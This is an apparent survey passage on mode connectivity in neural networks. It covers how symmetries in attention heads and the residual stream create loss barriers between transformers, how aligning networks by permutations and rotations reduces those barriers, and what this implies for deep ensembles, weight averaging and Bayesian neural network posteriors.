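Transformers, the design behind today's language models and many image models, have other symmetries besides neuron order, so two of them can compute the same function and still have a loss barrier between them that no reordering of neurons removes. In *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) tested how much these symmetries matter by training small vision transformers (ViTs) on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. The barrier between two networks averaged 1.69 before alignment. It fell to 0.45 when alignment could only reorder the networks' main channels, and to zero when it could also rotate them.

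### The symmetries of attention

A transformer splits its input into tokens, such as word fragments or image patches, and represents each one as a list of numbers. An attention head multiplies each token's list by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It scores the relevance of token $n$ to token $m$ by the dot product of $m$'s query and $n$'s key. For each token $m$, softmax turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The head uses these numbers to take a weighted average of the values, then multiplies the result by an output matrix.

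If we write each token as a row $x$, the score is

$$(x_mW_Q)(x_nW_K)^\top = x_m\,W_QW_K^\top\,x_n^\top$$

The query and key weights affect the score only through their product. For any invertible matrix $M$, we can therefore replace $W_Q$ by $W_QM$ and $W_K$ by $W_K(M^{-1})^\top$, because

$$(W_QM)\big(W_K(M^{-1})^\top\big)^\top = W_QMM^{-1}W_K^\top = W_QW_K^\top$$

The same holds for values and outputs. Token $n$ contributes $x_nW_VW_O$, so replacing $W_V$ by $W_VN$ and $W_O$ by $N^{-1}W_O$ changes nothing. A layer adds up the outputs of its heads, so the order of the heads doesn't matter either.

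The smallest example of a barrier from this symmetry is a head whose queries and keys are single numbers. Taking $M=-1$ flips the sign of all its query and key weights and leaves every score unchanged. But averaging the original head with the flipped one makes all these weights zero, so every score is zero and the head attends equally to every token. Reordering can't prevent this because there is only one coordinate to reorder.

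Heads in real networks have far more freedom. ViT-Base, a standard vision transformer, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, and each query and key has 64 numbers. Each head's $M$ and $N$ together contain $2\times64^2 = 8{,}192$ free numbers, or about 1.2 million for the whole network. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that the changes made by $M$ and $N$ and the order of the heads are the only symmetries of an attention layer, apart from special cases such as two heads with the same query–key product.

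Position encoding can reduce this freedom. Attention by itself ignores the order of the tokens, so older transformers add a position-dependent vector to each token, which leaves the symmetries intact. Many recent language models use rotary encoding instead, which rotates queries and keys by angles that depend on their positions. The score becomes

$$x_m\,W_QR_{m-n}W_K^\top\,x_n^\top$$

where $R_{m-n}$ rotates each successive pair of coordinates at a speed of its own. Inserting $M$ now gives $MR_{m-n}M^{-1}$ in the middle, which equals $R_{m-n}$ for all positions only if $M$ commutes with these rotations. It must therefore rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates separately, which takes two numbers per pair. A head of size 64 keeps 64 free numbers in $M$ instead of 4,096. Tran and colleagues proved that no other changes to the query and key weights are possible, again apart from special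 cases. Nothing comes between the values and the output matrix, so $N$ can still be any invertible matrix.

### Rotating the residual stream

Every block of a transformer adds its output to a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. The blocks of a residual network must share one order of channels, but those of a transformer can share any rotation. This works because the only nonlinear operation applied directly to the stream is normalisation. One common kind, RMSNorm, divides a token's list by its root-mean-square size. A rotation or reflection $G$ doesn't change that size, so

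$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(xG) = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(x)\,G$$

We can therefore multiply all the weights that write to the stream by $G$, and undo this with $G^\top$ in all the weights that read from it. Layer normalisation also subtracts the mean, and both kinds usually multiply each coordinate by a learned factor. The equation would not hold with these operations in place, but we can first fold them into the neighbouring weight matrices without changing the network's function.

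The feed-forward layers, which alternate with attention, apply a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Rotating their neurons would change what the layers compute, so these layers mostly allow only reordering.

Not every symmetry causes a barrier. Zhao and colleagues point out that adding the same vector to every row of the weights that feed a softmax leaves its output unchanged. If two networks differ only by such a shift, averaging them halves the shift, and the output stays the same.

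### Curves made of solutions

The product $W_QW_K^\top$ is a small linear network inside each head, and linear networks are simple enough that we can describe all their solutions. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* does this for networks with square weight matrices. With two layers, the perfect solutions satisfy $W_2W_1=A$ for some fixed invertible $A$. We can choose any invertible $W_1$, and $W_2$ must then be $AW_1^{-1}$.

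The determinant of $W_1$ can't change sign along a continuous path without passing through zero, where $W_1$ has no inverse. The perfect solutions therefore form two separate pieces, one where the determinant is positive and one where it is negative. Any two solutions in the same piece can be connected at zero loss by changing $M$ continuously, but every path between the pieces, even a curved one, has nonzero loss somewhere.

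Swapping two neurons swaps two rows of $W_1$ and flips the sign of its determinant. So if two solutions are in different pieces, one swap moves the first into the piece that contains the second, and the continuous symmetry then gives a zero-loss curve between them. With $l$ layers there are $2^{l-1}$ pieces, regardless of width. If each hidden layer has at least two neurons, a suitable reordering within these layers again puts any two solutions in the same piece, where a zero-loss curve connects them.

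These paths are usually curved, and averaging weights requires a straight one. The paper shows that if a curve of solutions has curvature at most $\kappa$ and its ends are a distance $d$ apart, the straight line between the ends stays within about $\kappa d^2/8$ of the solutions when $\kappa d$ is small. Halving $d$ divides this bound by four, so it makes sense to choose the $M$, $N$ and $G$ that bring two transformers as close together as possible.

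### Generalised alignment

Theus and colleagues extended weight matching to these symmetries. Their data-free version has five steps:

1. Fold the extra operations of the normalisation layers into the neighbouring weights.
2. Collect all the weights that read from or write to the residual stream, and find the rotation or reflection that brings B's closest to A's. This problem has an exact solution.
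3. Match B's heads to A's by comparing the products $W_QW_K^\top$ and $W_VW_O$, which don't depend on $M$ or $N$.
4. Match the neurons of the feed-forward layers by their weights.
5. Repeat, because the best rotation depends on the matching and vice versa.

When rotations were allowed, the barrier between ViTs fell for about five rounds and then levelled off. Further rounds made no real difference when the residual stream could only be reordered.

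A second version, learned matching, starts from this result and adjusts the transformations by gradient descent. Each training step lowers the loss of the network at a random position between 0.4 and 0.6 on the line. The table gives loss barriers on test data for networks trained from scratch. The ViTs have six layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers. The language model is a small version of GPT-2 with six layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers, trained on BookCorpus, a collection of books.

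| Alignment | ViT, CIFAR-10 | ViT, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching with rotation | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, stream reordered only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching with rotation | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The loss of a language model is the logarithm of its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. A barrier of 0.41 multiplies perplexity by about 1.5, so the two language models are still not connected, though they are much closer to it than before.

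Learned matching kept almost all the reorderings that weight matching had found. It improved mainly the rotation, usually changing it by less than 45°. When it started from the weight-matching solution, the ViTs reached zero barrier within one or two epochs, but without that start a barrier remained after 15 epochs.

Theus and colleagues describe each head by its two products instead of searching for $M$ and $N$. Their zero barriers are therefore for paths that average these products, which are straight in those coordinates but curved in the original weights. The average of two products can have twice the rank of either, in which case a head of the original size can't compute it. This makes the test slightly easier to pass than the one that earlier work applied to ResNets.

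Tran and colleagues search for $M$ and $N$ by first matching the heads by their products, then finding the matrices that bring each matched pair's weights closest together. With rotary encoding, the search for $M$ splits into a separate small problem for each pair of coordinates. They tested the method on six-layer transformers that differed only in their first attention layer. Matching the heads alone left 62% to 91% of the loss barrier. Rotating or reflecting the coordinates within each head reduced this to 10% to 16%, and the full search reduced it to roughly 7% to 12%. Most of the barrier in these networks therefore came from the arbitrary coordinates inside the heads rather than from the order of the heads.

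### Pretrained networks with billions of weights

Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, aligned pairs of published networks instead of training their own. They started from weight matching, then trained the rotations of the stream and the matrices inside the heads of *both* networks, using the loss at random points along the whole line between them. The table gives the barriers they measured on ImageNet for vision and on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, for language. The number in a language model's name is its count of weights.

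| Pair | No alignment | After alignment |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-Base | 6.57 | 0.82 |
| ViT-Large | 6.47 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 0.23 |
| Hugging Face 1.8B | 7.50 | 0.55 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | 1.53 |

The two networks in each pair come from separate training runs, not from one shared checkpoint. One Pythia network was trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and the other on a deduplicated version. The two 1.8B networks were trained on different datasets. In the ViT-Base pair, one network was trained on a larger image dataset before ImageNet, and the other only on ImageNet.

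The largest independently trained transformers between which anyone has shown a low barrier are a pair of Pythia-6.9B models. OLMo-7B is slightly larger, but on the path between two OLMo-7B models, perplexity rises from about 11 at the endpoints to 52 in the middle. Li and Shen conclude that something besides size must matter, such as the data, the starting weights or the course of training.

Even the Pythia result is weaker than it looks. The two endpoints have perplexities of 13.2 and 13.0, and the midpoint has 15.7, but a tenth of the way in from either end, perplexity is only 9.7 or 9.8. The alignment was trained on WikiText, so the networks between the endpoints, unlike the endpoints themselves, have probably adapted to it. The barrier between the two lower-perplexity networks is about 0.48, compared with 0.18 between the endpoints.

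Even after alignment, interpolation also greatly reduces accuracy on other tasks. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original Pythia-1B scores 83.9% and the aligned interpolated network 64.4%, compared with 35.5% without alignment. On PIQA, which asks about everyday physical situations, accuracy falls from 71.0% to 56.4%; guessing would score 50%. Li and Shen suggest that training the alignment on more text might help. In vision, ViT-Large's ImageNet accuracy drops to 69.4% at the worst point on the path between two networks, about 15 points below the endpoints. By the standards used for ResNets, none of these pairs shares a basin.

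Some of the barrier may remain because the search did not find the best alignment. As with reorderings, any alignment possible by transforming both networks is also possible by transforming only one. Yet transforming both lowered the barrier from 1.05 to 0.82 for ViT-Base and from 0.27 to 0.18 for Pythia-160M, so the one-sided search had missed better alignments.

The gains also depended on the symmetries inside the heads. Removing the changes to query and key weights raised the ViT-Base barrier from 0.82 to 0.97, and removing the changes to value and output weights raised it to 1.17. For Pythia-160M, removing the query–key changes made no difference, while removing the value–output changes doubled the barrier. Pythia's rotary encoding restricts the query–key changes, which may be why they contributed so little.

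Tran and colleagues got more negative results on large datasets. They gave parts of a trained transformer new random weights, retrained only those parts and compared the outcomes of different seeds. When they replaced the first attention layer or all the attention layers, the networks were connected after alignment. But these networks share all their frozen weights, so this is weak evidence about independently trained networks. When they replaced every layer, the networks were connected only on small datasets, and not on ImageNet or any of the three large text datasets they tried.

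This doesn't contradict Li and Shen, because Tran and colleagues chose their alignment by comparing weights. Weight matching also failed almost completely in Li and Shen's experiments, lowering the ViT-Base barrier only from 6.57 to 6.50 and raising the Pythia-1B barrier from 4.60 to 4.75. Only training on the loss brought these barriers down. Tran and colleagues also say their failures don't rule out connectivity.

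### Networks trained by different optimisers

Most of these experiments trained both networks with the same optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, compared AdamW, the usual choice for transformers, with Muon, a newer optimiser that makes each update about equally strong in every direction. The two favour different solutions because, with weight decay of strength $\lambda$, AdamW converges to solutions where no single weight is larger than $1/\lambda$, while Muon converges to solutions where no weight matrix stretches its input by more than $1/\lambda$.

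In a small enough network, this difference can create a barrier that no path avoids. Zhang and colleagues use two ReLU neurons without offsets and data that come in opposite pairs, $x$ and $-x$, all with nonzero targets. A neuron can be active on only one member of a pair, so a perfect solution must assign one member to each neuron. To change this assignment, a neuron has to pass through a point where it is active on neither member, and at least one of the two inputs then gets an output of 0 instead of its target. Different assignments therefore lie in disconnected pieces of the solution set. Reordering the neurons can move a solution into another piece only if the two assignments differ just by a swap of the neurons' roles.

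Zhang and colleagues constructed data for which AdamW's solutions and Muon's have different assignments, even after a swap. Every path between them, straight or curved, reaches a loss of at least ½. For sufficiently wide networks with one hidden layer, they proved that the solutions allowed by each optimiser's constraint form a connected set. Whether the sets for different optimisers overlap depends on the data and the weight decay.

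They also trained small GPT-2 networks of about 30 million weights from scratch on five text datasets, and aligned pairs trained with the same optimiser, using the method of Theus and colleagues. The barriers along the straight line between aligned networks were 0.26 to 0.45 for AdamW and 0.18 to 0.43 for Muon. Adding one trained bend to the path, as Garipov and colleagues had done, lowered them to 0.06 or less. So even at this size, alignment does not yet make language models trained the same way linearly connected.

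A bent path also connected an AdamW network to a Muon network of about 50 million weights, and the loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55 along it. The weights changed smoothly from AdamW's typical pattern, where a few directions dominate, to Muon's more even one. The barrier from the two-neuron example therefore doesn't appear here, though a bent path is much weaker evidence of a shared basin than a straight one. In a related test, networks along a path between AdamW and Muon networks trained on one text dataset had a lower loss on another dataset than the weighted average of the endpoints' losses.

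### Barriers between different strategies

A common starting point doesn't guarantee a shared basin either. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) describes linear connectivity as common among networks that share their early training and among networks that have been aligned. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, found an exception to the first case in text classifiers fine-tuned from the same pretrained language model, BERT. The classifiers differed only in the order of their fine-tuning data and the random starting weights of the final layer.

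One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. "The dog scared the cat" implies that the cat was scared by the dog, but not that the dog was scared by the cat. A classifier that only checks for shared words gets the first right and the second wrong. The classifiers had similar accuracy on ordinary test data, but some did far better than others on a set of such misleading pairs.

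Classifiers that did well on the misleading pairs were linearly connected to one another, and so were those that did badly, but loss barriers separated the two groups. The barriers appeared on ordinary data, where the groups had performed about equally well. Juneja and colleagues found similar groups in two other tasks, recognising paraphrases and judging whether sentences are grammatical.

They sorted the classifiers using the largest barrier anywhere on the line between two networks, which also detects humps like the one hidden in the Pythia-6.9B result. This measure predicted performance on the misleading pairs much better than the sharpness of the loss around each classifier. More training didn't merge the groups. Some paraphrase classifiers near the boundary drifted towards the group that generalised better, but those near the centre of either group became more firmly part of it.

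Juneja and colleagues measured these barriers without aligning the networks, so aligning them might lower the barriers. But different neuron orders are an unlikely cause, because every classifier started from the same pretrained network. More plausibly, the two groups had learned to solve the task in different ways.

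## What alignment changes about ensemble diversity

Reordering the neurons of an ensemble's members moves them around in weight space without changing anything they predict. If $\pi_i$ is the reordering we apply to member $i$, then for every input $x$

$$\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M f_{\pi_i(\theta_i)}(x)=\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^M f_{\theta_i}(x)$$

because the two sums are equal term by term. The ensemble keeps its accuracy, and its members disagree on exactly the same images as before. Its calibration, which is how well its confidence matches how often it is right, also stays the same. This holds on any data and for any reordering, whether or not it removes a barrier. Renormalisation makes no difference here, since it only alters the networks between the endpoints.

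Suppose two classifiers each mislabel 10 images out of 100, and 4 of those images are the same. Each classifier is then wrong on 6 images that the other gets right, so they disagree on at least 12. They may also choose different wrong labels on some or all of the 4 shared errors, which could raise the total to as many as 16. If we align the two networks and the barrier disappears, they still disagree on the same images.

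Two networks in the same basin can compute different functions. A simple example is a model with no hidden neurons, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, trained on a single example, $x = (1,1)$ with target 1. Every pair of weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ fits it perfectly, and these pairs form a straight line. The solutions $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are in the same basin because the training loss is zero everywhere on the line between them, but for the new input $x = (1,0)$ the first predicts 1 and the second predicts 0. The squared error is convex in these weights, so there is no barrier between the two solutions on test data either.

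Networks that never disagree can also have a high barrier between them. For two shuffled copies of one VGG-16, the barrier reaches chance level. Barriers can still indicate differences in behaviour when neuron order isn't a factor, as in the BERT classifiers that Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned from one pretrained network.

### Whether one basin is enough

If every seed leads to a reordered copy of the same basin, moving between copies can't add diversity to an ensemble, because each copy contains exactly the same functions. And if all the members of a deep ensemble can be aligned jointly, the basin around the first member contains an ensemble exactly as good as the original. The claim that an ensemble gains nothing by visiting other basins is therefore partly right.

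Alignment shows that a good ensemble exists somewhere in the basin, but it doesn't follow that we could have found its other members by sampling around the first solution. We found them by training from scratch, and only then moved them next to the first.

The distances between solutions suggest that sampling locally around one trained network would rarely reach another, even after alignment. When Crisostomi and colleagues aligned double-width ResNet-20s, the cosine similarity between two networks rose from about 0.12 to 0.31. Two vectors of length $r$ with cosine similarity $c$ are $r\sqrt{2-2c}$ apart, so alignment shortened the distance from about $1.33r$ to $1.17r$. Each network was still further from the other than from the point where all weights are zero. In the 274,000-dimensional weight space of a standard ResNet-20, a random direction typically has a cosine similarity of only about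 0.002 with the direction to any particular solution. Other useful solutions may be closer, so we need experiments to measure how much diversity local sampling can reach.

### Disagreement within and between runs

The contrast between local and global ensembles comes largely from Fort and colleagues, who compared networks by their predictions as well as their weights. On CIFAR-10 they trained a small convolutional network to 64% accuracy, a medium one to 71% and a ResNet20 to 90%. They also ran some of the tests on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

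They compared the final networks from different seeds with checkpoints from a single run, and with four kinds of samples taken around a trained network:

- networks reached by stepping away from it in random directions
- networks with some neurons randomly switched off (dropout)
- draws from a normal distribution fitted to each weight separately over the last steps of training
- draws from a normal distribution that also captures the main directions in which the weights moved together

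Fort and colleagues measure diversity as the share of test images that two networks label differently. They divide this share by the error rate of the sampled network, because less accurate networks disagree more even if they have learned nothing different. In the example with 100 images, the result is between 1.2 and 1.6.

They also worked out what to expect in two extreme cases. If two networks with accuracies $a$ and $a^*$ make independent errors on a task with $C$ classes, they agree only when both are right or both choose the same wrong label. They therefore disagree on a share

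$$1-a\,a^*-\frac{(1-a)(1-a^*)}{C-1}$$

of the images. For two networks with 90% accuracy and ten classes, this is 18.9%, or 1.89 after dividing by the error rate. At the other extreme, the second network is just the first with some of its labels changed at random. If each label changes with probability $p$, the disagreement is $p$ and the accuracy falls to

$$a = a^*(1-p)+\frac{p(1-a^*)}{C-1}$$

To reach 12% disagreement this way, a network's accuracy has to drop from 90% to about 79%. An ensemble gains little from this kind of diversity, since almost every changed label is a new mistake.

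Independently trained networks combined accuracy and diversity much better than any of the four kinds of samples, though they didn't reach the limit for independent errors. The gap was wider for harder tasks and more powerful networks. Samples could be fairly far from the original solution in weight space and still make similar predictions.

The difference also shows up on unfamiliar images. Fort and colleagues tested the medium network, trained on CIFAR-10, on house numbers from SVHN, which belong to none of the CIFAR-10 classes. An ensemble should have low confidence on such images, and its confidence falls when its members disagree. The table gives the Jensen–Shannon divergence among five networks, which measures how far their predicted probabilities are from their average.

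| How the five networks were obtained | Divergence on SVHN |
|---|---|
| Independent runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one solution | 0.155 |
| Checkpoints from one run | 0.153 |
| Normal distribution with the main joint directions | 0.087 |
| Normal distribution, each weight separately | 0.034 |

Fort and colleagues tested a semi-local method, a sampler that raises and lowers the learning rate in cycles of 50 epochs, which should move it from one solution to another. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 networks from different cycles of one run were also less diverse than networks from independent runs, by a statistically significant margin. Fort and colleagues suspect that the shared starting weights caused the difference.

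Alignment can't overturn these results, because they compare predictions, and reordering a network's neurons doesn't change its predictions. It would change another finding, that the weight vectors of independent networks are almost orthogonal, since part of that angle comes from the arbitrary order of the neurons. So the experiments give strong evidence that independent runs find different functions, but don't show that those functions have to come from different basins.

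They also don't show how much diversity a basin contains. All four kinds of samples come from simple procedures that aren't designed to find networks that are both accurate and different from one another. A harder test is to train the members to be both while keeping them linearly connected, as Lion and colleagues do.

Sadrtdinov and colleagues later measured the gap for pretrained networks. They fine-tuned ResNet-50s pretrained on ImageNet, either with labels or with a self-supervised method that doesn't need them. In a local ensemble, all five members start from one pretrained network, and the researchers confirmed that no significant barriers separated them. In a global ensemble, each member starts from a separately pretrained network. The table gives test accuracy in per cent. SUN-397 is a set of photographs of 397 kinds of scene.

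| Pretraining | Task | Local | Global | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | CIFAR-10 | 97.52 | 97.69 | 0.17 |
| With labels | CIFAR-100 | 85.65 | 86.82 | 1.17 |
| With labels | SUN-397 | 62.23 | 64.65 | 2.42 |
| Self-supervised | CIFAR-10 | 97.97 | 98.14 | 0.17 |
| Self-supervised | CIFAR-100 | 87.33 | 88.10 | 0.77 |
| Self-supervised | SUN-397 | 65.77 | 67.04 | 1.27 |

The global ensemble is better every time but needs four extra rounds of pretraining, and on CIFAR-10 the difference is tiny. Aligning the members of the global ensembles would not change any of these gaps.

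### Four ways to classify an ensemble

Although alignment blurs the line between local and global methods, Sadrtdinov and colleagues keep the distinction because no existing local or semi-local method finds networks as diverse as independent training does. This claim is about the diversity the methods achieve and doesn't depend on where the barriers are. A better alignment algorithm therefore wouldn't affect it, though a better local method could make it false.

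There are at least four criteria by which we could sort ensembles, and they often give different answers:

| Ensemble | Basin as trained | Basin after reordering | Training | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled copies of one network | separate | shared | one run | none |
| Independent, very wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 | separate | shared, if joint alignment works | independent | high |
| Independent ResNet50s on ImageNet | separate | separate with current methods | independent | high |
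| Networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint | usually shared | usually shared | shared start | lower |

Grouping ensembles by whether their members lie in different basins before alignment puts the shuffled copies of one network with the two deep ensembles, although an ensemble of these copies is no better than a single network. The claim that each seed in a deep ensemble samples a different basin relies on this criterion, which works in practice only because nobody builds ensembles out of shuffled copies.

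Allowing for reordering fixes this but creates another problem: it groups the shuffled copies with the very wide ResNets, whose predictions differ. The classification also depends on the method used to search for a reordering. Ito and colleagues connected standard-width VGG-11s that weight matching had failed to connect, so the same pair of networks could have changed from global to local in 2026 without any change in its predictions.

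How the members were trained is easy to find out and determines most of the compute needed to build the ensemble. It also predicts diversity fairly well but doesn't guarantee it. In the CIFAR-10 results above, separate pretraining adds just 0.17 points.

Measured disagreement is closest to what makes an ensemble useful, and reordering neurons can't change it. But it has drawbacks as a way of sorting ensembles. It varies with the test data, has no natural threshold between low and high, and has to be read together with accuracy, because random mistakes also count as disagreement. It also doesn't show whether we can average the members' weights.

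For an ensemble that averages predictions, it is most useful to report how the members were trained and how much they disagree at a given accuracy. Whether the members share a basin matters for weight averaging. If we reorder their neurons before averaging the weights, the relevant basin is the one they occupy after reordering.

### Averaged weights and averaged predictions

Even when the members of an ensemble share a basin, a single network with their average weights may perform worse than the ensemble. A zero barrier guarantees only that the midpoint's loss is no higher than the average loss of the endpoints, and an ensemble usually does better than that. The two methods give the same predictions if averaging the weights also averages the features all the way to the output, which Zhou and colleagues found to be approximately true of linearly connected networks. At ordinary widths, the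 difference can be large. On CIFAR-10, the aligned and renormalised average of five ResNet20s from Crisostomi and colleagues was 69% accurate, compared with 94.4% for a deep ensemble of five narrower ResNet20s.

Ainsworth and colleagues compared the two methods on networks trained on different data. They split the CIFAR-100 training set in two, with 20% of the images from the first 50 classes and 80% of those from the other 50 in one half, and the reverse in the second. They trained a ResNet20 on each half, aligned the two networks by weight matching and averaged their weights in various proportions.

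The best averaged network had a lower test loss than either of the two networks it was made from, but it wasn't more accurate. It also did worse than an ensemble that averaged the two networks' output scores and a single network trained on all the data. It was about as well calibrated as the ensemble and used half the memory and computation.

*REPAIR* repeated the experiment with batch-normalised networks and renormalisation. The lowest test loss fell from 1.73 to 1.30, and some averaged networks now beat both endpoints in accuracy as well. *REPAIR* attributes the improvement partly to renormalisation and partly to better endpoints.

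The averaged network may beat both endpoints because averaging cancels much of their opposite biases, rather than because it combines what they learned. Each endpoint saw four times as many images from one half of the classes, so it predicts those classes too often. As a control, *REPAIR* scaled down a single endpoint's scores for those 50 classes until its predictions on the test set were balanced. This correction improved either endpoint by more than the best averaging did. It relies on knowing that the test classes are equally common, which might not be the case in practice. Averaging endpoints that had already been corrected would be a clearer test of whether merging combines what they learned.

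Results on MNIST show the same mismatch between loss and accuracy. Ainsworth and colleagues merged five independently trained MLPs into one network. The merged network had a lower test loss (0.073) than the members' average (0.129), but its accuracy of 98.31% was below that of every member (98.54% to 98.71%). The members had fitted the training data perfectly and were probably overconfident. Averaging shrinks the activations, which would make the predictions less confident and so lower the loss on wrong predictions without correcting them.

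In another test, 32 MLPs were trained on random halves of the MNIST training set and then merged into one network. The merged network's calibration was competitive with that of the 32-member ensemble. Averaging aligned weights can therefore reproduce one benefit of an ensemble with less compute at inference, but it doesn't reliably match the accuracy gained by combining members that make different errors.

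### Symmetric copies in Bayesian posteriors

Bayesian neural networks raise a similar question. Instead of one set of weights, they use a probability distribution over all possible weights. The prior $p(\theta)$ describes which weights are plausible before training, and the training data $D$ turn it into the posterior, $p(\theta\mid D) \propto p(D\mid\theta)\,p(\theta)$. A prediction averages over every network in proportion to its posterior probability:

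$$p(y\mid x,D)=\int p(y\mid x,\theta)\,p(\theta\mid D)\,d\theta$$

A deep ensemble can be seen as a rough estimate of this average from a few samples. The posterior has many peaks, or modes, and methods that explore only one are often said to miss most of the diversity. Whether they do depends on how many modes are symmetric copies.

The usual prior is a normal distribution with the same variance for every weight, so reordering a network's neurons doesn't change its prior probability. The fit to the data doesn't change either, which means that every mode has an identical copy for each order of the neurons. Laurent, Aldea and Franchi (2023), in *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors*, write the posterior as a mixture of these copies with equal weights. If there are $N$ copies and $g(x)$ is the average prediction within one of them, the full average is

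$$\sum_{i=1}^N \frac1N\,g(x) = g(x)$$

A method that explores one complete copy therefore loses no diversity by ignoring the other $N-1$. But a complete copy can contain several modes that reordering neurons can't turn into one another, and a method that misses any of these loses diversity. Laurent and colleagues report that ensembles reach modes that aren't functionally equivalent, which fits the accuracy gains of deep ensembles.

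They estimate the posterior from the weights of large numbers of trained networks, so their results describe where training ends up, which may differ from the exact Bayesian posterior. In a toy network with two hidden neurons, a plot of 10,000 sets of trained weights shows the main mode twice, once for each order of the neurons.

Rescaling a ReLU neuron can also produce different weights that compute the same function. Weight decay favours the scaling with the smallest sum of squared weights. Laurent and colleagues proved that each network has only one such scaling, but a small network with 392 weights never reached it in training, even with weight decay. Entezari and colleagues left rescaling out of their conjecture on the grounds that training balances the weights on its own, and this result somewhat weakens their argument.

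We can also remove the copies in advance by fixing certain weights at constant values, so that the neurons are no longer interchangeable. Rochussen (2024) does this in *Structured Partial Stochasticity in Bayesian Neural Networks*, and Lim and colleagues did much the same for ordinary networks. This leaves one mode from each equivalent set, and Rochussen found that existing approximation methods then work better. Fixing weights might also rule out some functions that the original network could compute, although removing the copies alone would not.

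#### Copies that join up

In large networks, the copies may not be separate peaks. *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (Kobialka, Kolb and colleagues, 2026) studies ReLU networks with more neurons than the task needs. In such a network, two neurons can replace one. The first has the original neuron's incoming and outgoing weights multiplied by $\sqrt{\rho}$, and the second has them multiplied by $\sqrt{1-\rho}$. They contribute shares $\rho$ and $1-\rho$ of the original output, so the function is unchanged. The sum of the squared weights is also unchanged, so the posterior probability is the same for every $\rho$ between 0 and 1.

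If one neuron is unused, we can gradually transfer another neuron's function to it without making the network less probable at any point. Three such moves can swap any two neurons: move the first to the spare place, the second to the first's old place, and the first from the spare place to the second's old place. The reordered copies of the network then lie on one connected ridge of equal probability. The path along this ridge is curved, so it is consistent with the barriers on straight lines. Kobialka and colleagues drew up to 10 million samples and found that the posterior looks less fragmented in overparametrised networks.

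*On the Epistemic Uncertainty of Overparametrized Neural Networks* (2026) argues instead that if a sampler for a two-layer ReLU network moves continuously and treats all neurons alike, two neurons almost never become identical, so the sampler stays in one copy of the posterior and explores one mode. This seems to need a further assumption, because two neurons with several weights each can change places by moving around each other in weight space, without ever being identical. Which copy the sampler is in doesn't affect predictions, as long as it reaches all the different functions.

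#### Aligning whole distributions

*On permutation symmetries in Bayesian neural network posteriors* (Rossi, Singh and Hannagan, 2023) extended alignment from single networks to distributions over weights. It used variational inference, which approximates the posterior by giving each weight a normal distribution with its own mean and standard deviation. This method tends to settle on one mode, so runs with different seeds usually end in different regions of weight space.

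There are two ways to combine two such distributions, $q_A$ and $q_B$, and they correspond to averaging predictions and averaging weights. One can mix them, drawing networks from $q_A$ with probability $1-\tau$ and from $q_B$ with probability $\tau$. This never produces a barrier, for the same reason that an ensemble is never worse than its average member. It therefore reveals nothing about the region between the two. Rossi and colleagues instead moved one distribution gradually into the other by interpolating every mean and standard deviation:

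$$\mu_\tau=(1-\tau)\mu_A+\tau\mu_B,\qquad s_\tau=(1-\tau)s_A+\tau s_B$$

At each point, they drew networks from the distribution and measured the loss of their averaged predictions.

Without alignment, clear barriers separated the distributions. When weight matching was adapted to compare standard deviations as well as means, MLPs had no noticeable barrier on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and ResNet20s had almost none on CIFAR-10. Wider networks generally had lower barriers. At large widths, though, ordinary networks trained by SGD connected slightly better than the distributions, perhaps because independent normal distributions are too crude to describe the region around a solution.

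Rossi and colleagues conjecture that variational solutions in general are linearly connected once their neurons are suitably reordered. Their results support this for the networks they tested, but don't show whether the solutions are copies of each other. As with single networks, two aligned distributions can share a basin and still make different predictions, in which case a mixture of the two approximates the posterior better than either alone.

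Width alone doesn't replace alignment here. Ryum and Kang (2026), in *Width Can Connect Posterior Means Without Connecting Bayesian Predictions*, trained ResNet20s on CIFAR-10 with the settings of Rossi and colleagues and interpolated without reordering neurons. As width increased, the barrier between the networks at the centres of the two distributions fell, as in *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, but the barrier for the averaged Bayesian predictions stayed large. At 16 and 32 times the standard width, randomly sampling the weights reduced accuracy by about 54 percentage points more at the midpoint than at the endpoints.

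The cause is a weaker signal. Since the interference terms $W_AH_B$ and $W_BH_A$ are close to zero in very wide networks, a midpoint layer that receives $H_A+H_B$ computes

$$\frac{W_A+W_B}{2}(H_A+H_B)\approx\frac12\big(W_AH_A+W_BH_B\big)$$

At the midpoint, the output is half as large, relative to the input, as in the endpoint networks. The random variation in the weights is unchanged, so the variance of the noise relative to the signal is four times as high. Ryum and Kang measured median increases by factors of 3.9 and 3.8 at the two largest widths. When they reduced the standard deviations between the endpoints, halving them at the midpoint, the barrier at 32 times the standard width fell from 1.59 to 0.72. Alignment avoids most of the problem because each network's weights then respond to the other's features much as they do to their own.

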